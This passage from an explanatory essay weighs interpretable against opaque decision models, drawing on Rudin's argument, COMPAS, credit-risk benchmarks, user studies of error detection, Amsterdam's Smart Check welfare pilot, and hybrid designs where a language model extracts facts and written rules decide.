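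These measures make access safer but not cheaper. A lawyer could challenge a Robodebt demand with the averaging rule, the tax office's total and a set of payslips. The reporters in the Rotterdam case needed the model file and the training data. At OpenAI, the computing alone cost about $300 per transcript, and OpenAI had to raise its usual limits on how fast outsiders can use its models so that the investigators could finish their analysis in time. A newspaper or legal aid office would have struggled to pay for that analysis even if it had obtained the same transcripts.

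## Would simpler systems make reviews better?

Reviewing OpenAI's agents took a lot of work, partly because nobody could read the reasons for their actions in the model. An operator can avoid some of that work by starting with a system that people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that organisations should do this for decisions that seriously affect people's lives.

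Tools such as LIME explain a model with a simpler imitation of it. Rudin points out that if the imitation were perfect, the operator could use it and discard the original. The imitation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and if it matches the model 90 percent of the time, someone who sees only the explanation cannot tell which 10 percent it gets wrong. An imitation can also reach the same decisions from different inputs. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in American arrest data, so a formula that uses race may closely match a model that does not. ProPublica fitted a formula containing race to COMPAS scores, and Rudin thinks it wrongly concluded from the fit that COMPAS uses race. But ProPublica's comparison of false positive rates does not depend on that formula.

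Complicated systems also make ordinary mistakes more likely. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If staff mistype 1 percent of the entries, about 73 percent of questionnaires (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one error. A judge who cannot see the formula may not realise that the score ignores the seriousness of the current charge.

Rudin's other main premise is that readable models often lose little or no accuracy. On the Broward County data, a model with three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 percent. Readable results helped the team find faults in the data, and correcting those faults improved the predictions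 much more than changing the algorithm did.

The argument about imitations does not apply to counterfactual tests, which run the real model. COMPAS is also an awkward example of complexity, because the obstacle to reviewing it may be secrecy instead. Rudin suspects that people could read its formula if the developer published it.

Rudin proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require operators to report how well readable alternatives performed. Later reviewers could use that report to help judge whether the operator had a simpler option.

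### Reviewing a decision with a scorecard

Rudin reproduces a scorecard that estimates the chance of a new arrest within three years of release from prison. An algorithm derived the items and points from past data. The table applies the scorecard to a hypothetical 23-year-old man with three earlier arrests, one for breaking a local ordinance.

| Item | Points available | Original score | Corrected score |
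|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more earlier arrests | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five or more earlier arrests | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| An earlier arrest under a local ordinance | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 3 | 2 |
| Estimated risk | | 88.1% | 73.1% |

The reviewer checks each item against the court file and finds that the ordinance arrest belonged to another man with the same name. Without it, the prisoner still has two arrests, so his score drops by one point. If the prison refused early release to anyone above 80 percent, it refused him because of the mistaken arrest. The reviewer can do this without software, and can find other people at risk of the same error by listing everyone who got that point and scored exactly three.

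Reviewers can't tell from the scorecard whether 88.1 percent is an accurate estimate. They would need outcome data for that. The scorecard also can't tell them whether an ordinance arrest should count against someone, especially if police enforce ordinances mainly in some neighbourhoods.

Finding a short, accurate model is harder than using one. The program that found the three rules minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

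With λ set at 0.01, the program adds a rule only if that rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Such searches can take impractically long in the worst case, but this one took less than a minute on the Broward data.

### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

Recent comparisons support Rudin on some tables of data and contradict her on others. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan records. The table shows three of the methods. Logistic regression is a linear model that gives a probability, and people can read it if it has few features. CatBoost combines many decision trees, as Rotterdam's model does. TabPFN-3 is a neural network that its developers trained in advance on artificial tables.

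| Test | Logistic regression | CatBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC with 750 loans | 0.673 | 0.677 | 0.700 |
| AUC when 15% of borrowers default | 0.716 | 0.770 | 0.783 |
| AUC when 0.25% default | 0.689 | 0.683 | 0.718 |
| Average error in the predicted default rate | 0.08 points too low | 1.27 points too high | 1.42 points too low |

AUC measures how well a method ranks borrowers by risk, as it did for patients in the sepsis studies. In the second test, TabPFN-3's lead over logistic regression could matter to a bank and its customers. But with little data or very few defaults, logistic regression roughly matched CatBoost, and logistic regression was best at predicting the overall default rate.

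TabPFN-3 also complicates the decision record. A lender gives it a table of past loans along with each new application, rather than retraining it. To reproduce a refusal, a reviewer would therefore need the exact table the lender supplied with that application. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) warns that models of this type are replacing more transparent ones, which makes faults harder to find.

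The gap is much larger on some other data. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets, using a score on which 1 is perfect. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and the best opaque model 0.716. On another, the scores were 0.358 and 0.974. A single decision tree reached 0.932 on that second dataset, so the choice of readable model also matters, although a tree that accurate may be too large to read.

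Some readable models are also stronger competitors than logistic regression. An explainable boosting machine learns a separate curve for each feature, sometimes adds a few pairs of features, and sums the results. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) found that these machines performed strongly among readable models, but Baesens and colleagues did not include them. Additive models like these do well on small tables and worse where many features interact, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026). An operator can't easily predict which model will perform best. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for tasks that sort cases into categories.

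Baesens and colleagues describe deep neural networks as the uncontested state of the art for photographs and free text. Rudin argues that developers can make parts of an image model readable without losing accuracy, but a radiologist still could not work through its calculations by hand as the reviewer did with the scorecard. A scorecard also cannot do an agent's job. An operator who insists on a readable model for these tasks has to give up the automation or limit the opaque model to one part of the work.

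### Do people notice a readable model's mistakes?

A readable model helps a reviewer only if people who can see how it works also notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018).

In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments in New York. The researchers randomly gave 998 of them help from a model that used either two or eight features, with its formula visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment, and every version of the model gave the same rounded price for all but one of them. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

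People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's output, but they did not follow its good predictions significantly more closely than people who had the hidden eight-feature version. The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the predicted price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result.

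The other two experiments suggest why. When people estimated the prices before they saw any model, those who were then shown the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When the researchers pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. Reviewers can guard against this by deciding a case before they look at the model's logic, as they would in a blind re-decision.

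The participants were members of the public who had not been asked to audit the model. A professional looking for errors might do better with the same formula. Later studies have had mixed results. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people relied less on an AI's wrong answers when highlighting made it obvious that its route crossed a wall. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people predicted demand for bicycles. Their average error was 108.75 with a visible model and 115.90 with a hidden one, which was not a significant difference. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, lists both low and high detection rates for wrong decisions.

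*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of real policy settings that supports only half of Rudin's case. The study found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but readable models were not inherently easier to explain.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam followed much of Rudin's advice when it began designing Smart Check in 2019. The software was meant to choose which welfare applications investigators should examine. Investigators could demand bank statements from flagged applicants or visit their homes, but a flag did not automatically lead to rejection. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and less bias than its caseworkers showed.

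The model was an explainable boosting machine with 15 features, such as the applicant's assets and number of recorded addresses. It did not use gender, nationality or age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a council representing welfare recipients persuaded the city to use fewer features and leave out age. In March 2022 the council still called for the experiment to stop, arguing that the method was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

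The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports obtained the results by group, which include these figures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
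| Share flagged among those who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests the reverse. As with COMPAS, someone had to choose between measures, and the city chose the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. People with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with Western ones. The city also tested its caseworkers and found that they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

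To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had merited investigation and more to those whose cases had not, and did the opposite for Western applicants. In the next test, most of the difference by nationality disappeared. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened, but the city had not checked for bias against parents.

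In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was barely better at finding cases worth investigating. Its bias had also reversed. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. In November the official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for advice from Deloitte. It went back to relying on its caseworkers, although it had found bias in their decisions too and had not corrected it.

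Chance may explain part of the reversal. Suppose the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 12.3 percent of the men and 15 percent of the women. That is also a 22 percent gap, but the 95 percent interval for the difference would run from about −0.7 to 6.1 percentage points, so the true difference could be zero.

Because the model was readable, the reporters could see how each feature affected an invented applicant's score. But they and the city found the bias by comparing outcomes between groups, which they could also have done with an opaque model. Lighthouse Reports could partly explain why the model flagged too many people. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people, so the threshold was probably too low. The reporters found it harder to explain why the bias had reversed.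 They also couldn't tell from the model's curves whether caseworkers had labelled the training cases correctly, and the city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation.

Poor records limited the review even though the model was readable. When the city reran parts of its analysis for the reporters, it could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test cases. Accounts of the pilot also conflict. Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August, while the software's entry in the official Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, dates it from April to July. The Pulitzer Center describes a caseworker reviewing the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model replaced the caseworker's review, leaving the city nothing to compare it with. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the software as out of use but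 still describes it as better than staff at choosing cases.

### A language model reads and a written rule decides

An operator can also use an opaque model for the part of the task that needs one and written rules for the rest. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes a design in which a language model reads a document and answers one question in a fixed format. The software checks what it can, such as whether a quotation occurs in the document, and stores the answer with its source. Written rules then accept or reject the stored answer and make the decision.

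Suppose a benefit is closed to anyone with an income above £50 a week. A claimant writes: "I look after my sister's children, and she gives me £60 a week for their food." The model records an income of £60 and quotes the end of the sentence, and the software refuses the claim. A reviewer can see at once that the software applied the rule correctly to the stored fact. The quotation is genuine, so it passes the automatic check. But the model was wrong to treat the money as the claimant's income, because it was for the children's food. The reviewer corrects that one fact and reruns the rule, and the software approves the claim. This works even if the supplier has withdrawn the language model.

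Finding out how often the model misreads letters is harder, because it requires a blind check of a random sample. Omissions are particularly easy to miss. If a letter mentions a disability that exempts the claimant from the income limit and the model does not record it, the file contains no entry for a reviewer to question. A rule can also be readable but unlawful, as Robodebt's averaging step was for years.

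In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme tested this division of work on 100 invented American tax cases. They asked language models to calculate the tax directly, to translate both the law and the facts into a program, or to translate only the facts, using five similar solved cases and tax rules that people had already coded. An answer had to be right to the nearest dollar. Each entry gives the numbers correct, wrong and unanswered.

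| Model | Direct calculation | Model translates law and facts | Model translates facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76, 24, 0 | 53, 13, 34 | 86, 9, 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48, 52, 0 | 39, 31, 30 | 87, 8, 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74, 26, 0 | 38, 10, 52 | 40, 16, 44 |

With hand-coded rules, the two OpenAI models made far fewer mistakes, but DeepSeek-R1 often failed to produce a usable program. When GPT-4.1 answered only if its direct calculation agreed with the rule-based result, it made no mistakes but left 53 cases unanswered. Jurayj and colleagues note that an auditor can inspect the program afterwards and know that it produced the answer, which is not true of a chain of thought. Their cases were easier than real ones in one respect, because the researchers used tax provisions edited to remove ambiguity. The models date from 2025, so current ones may misread fewer facts.

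Coding the law by hand takes a lot of work. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a system in which a language model drafts the rules from legislation and links each one to its source clause. A reviewer can compare any rule with the law. But if the model misreads a clause, the error affects every claim that depends on that clause.

Wording can influence a language model too. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) describes a test in which researchers rewrite a complaint in different styles and check whether the remedy changes. Two other language models, which are not shown the decisions, compare each version with the original and list any changes in amounts, dates or other facts. A reviewer could test the claimant's letter the same way, to see whether a plainer or more formal version still produces an income of £60.

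*Hybrid AI Patterns* advises against this design when nobody knows how to write the decision as a rule. The design could suit a benefit with a fixed income limit, but it would not have solved Amsterdam's problem, because the city's staff did not agree on what made an application worth investigating.
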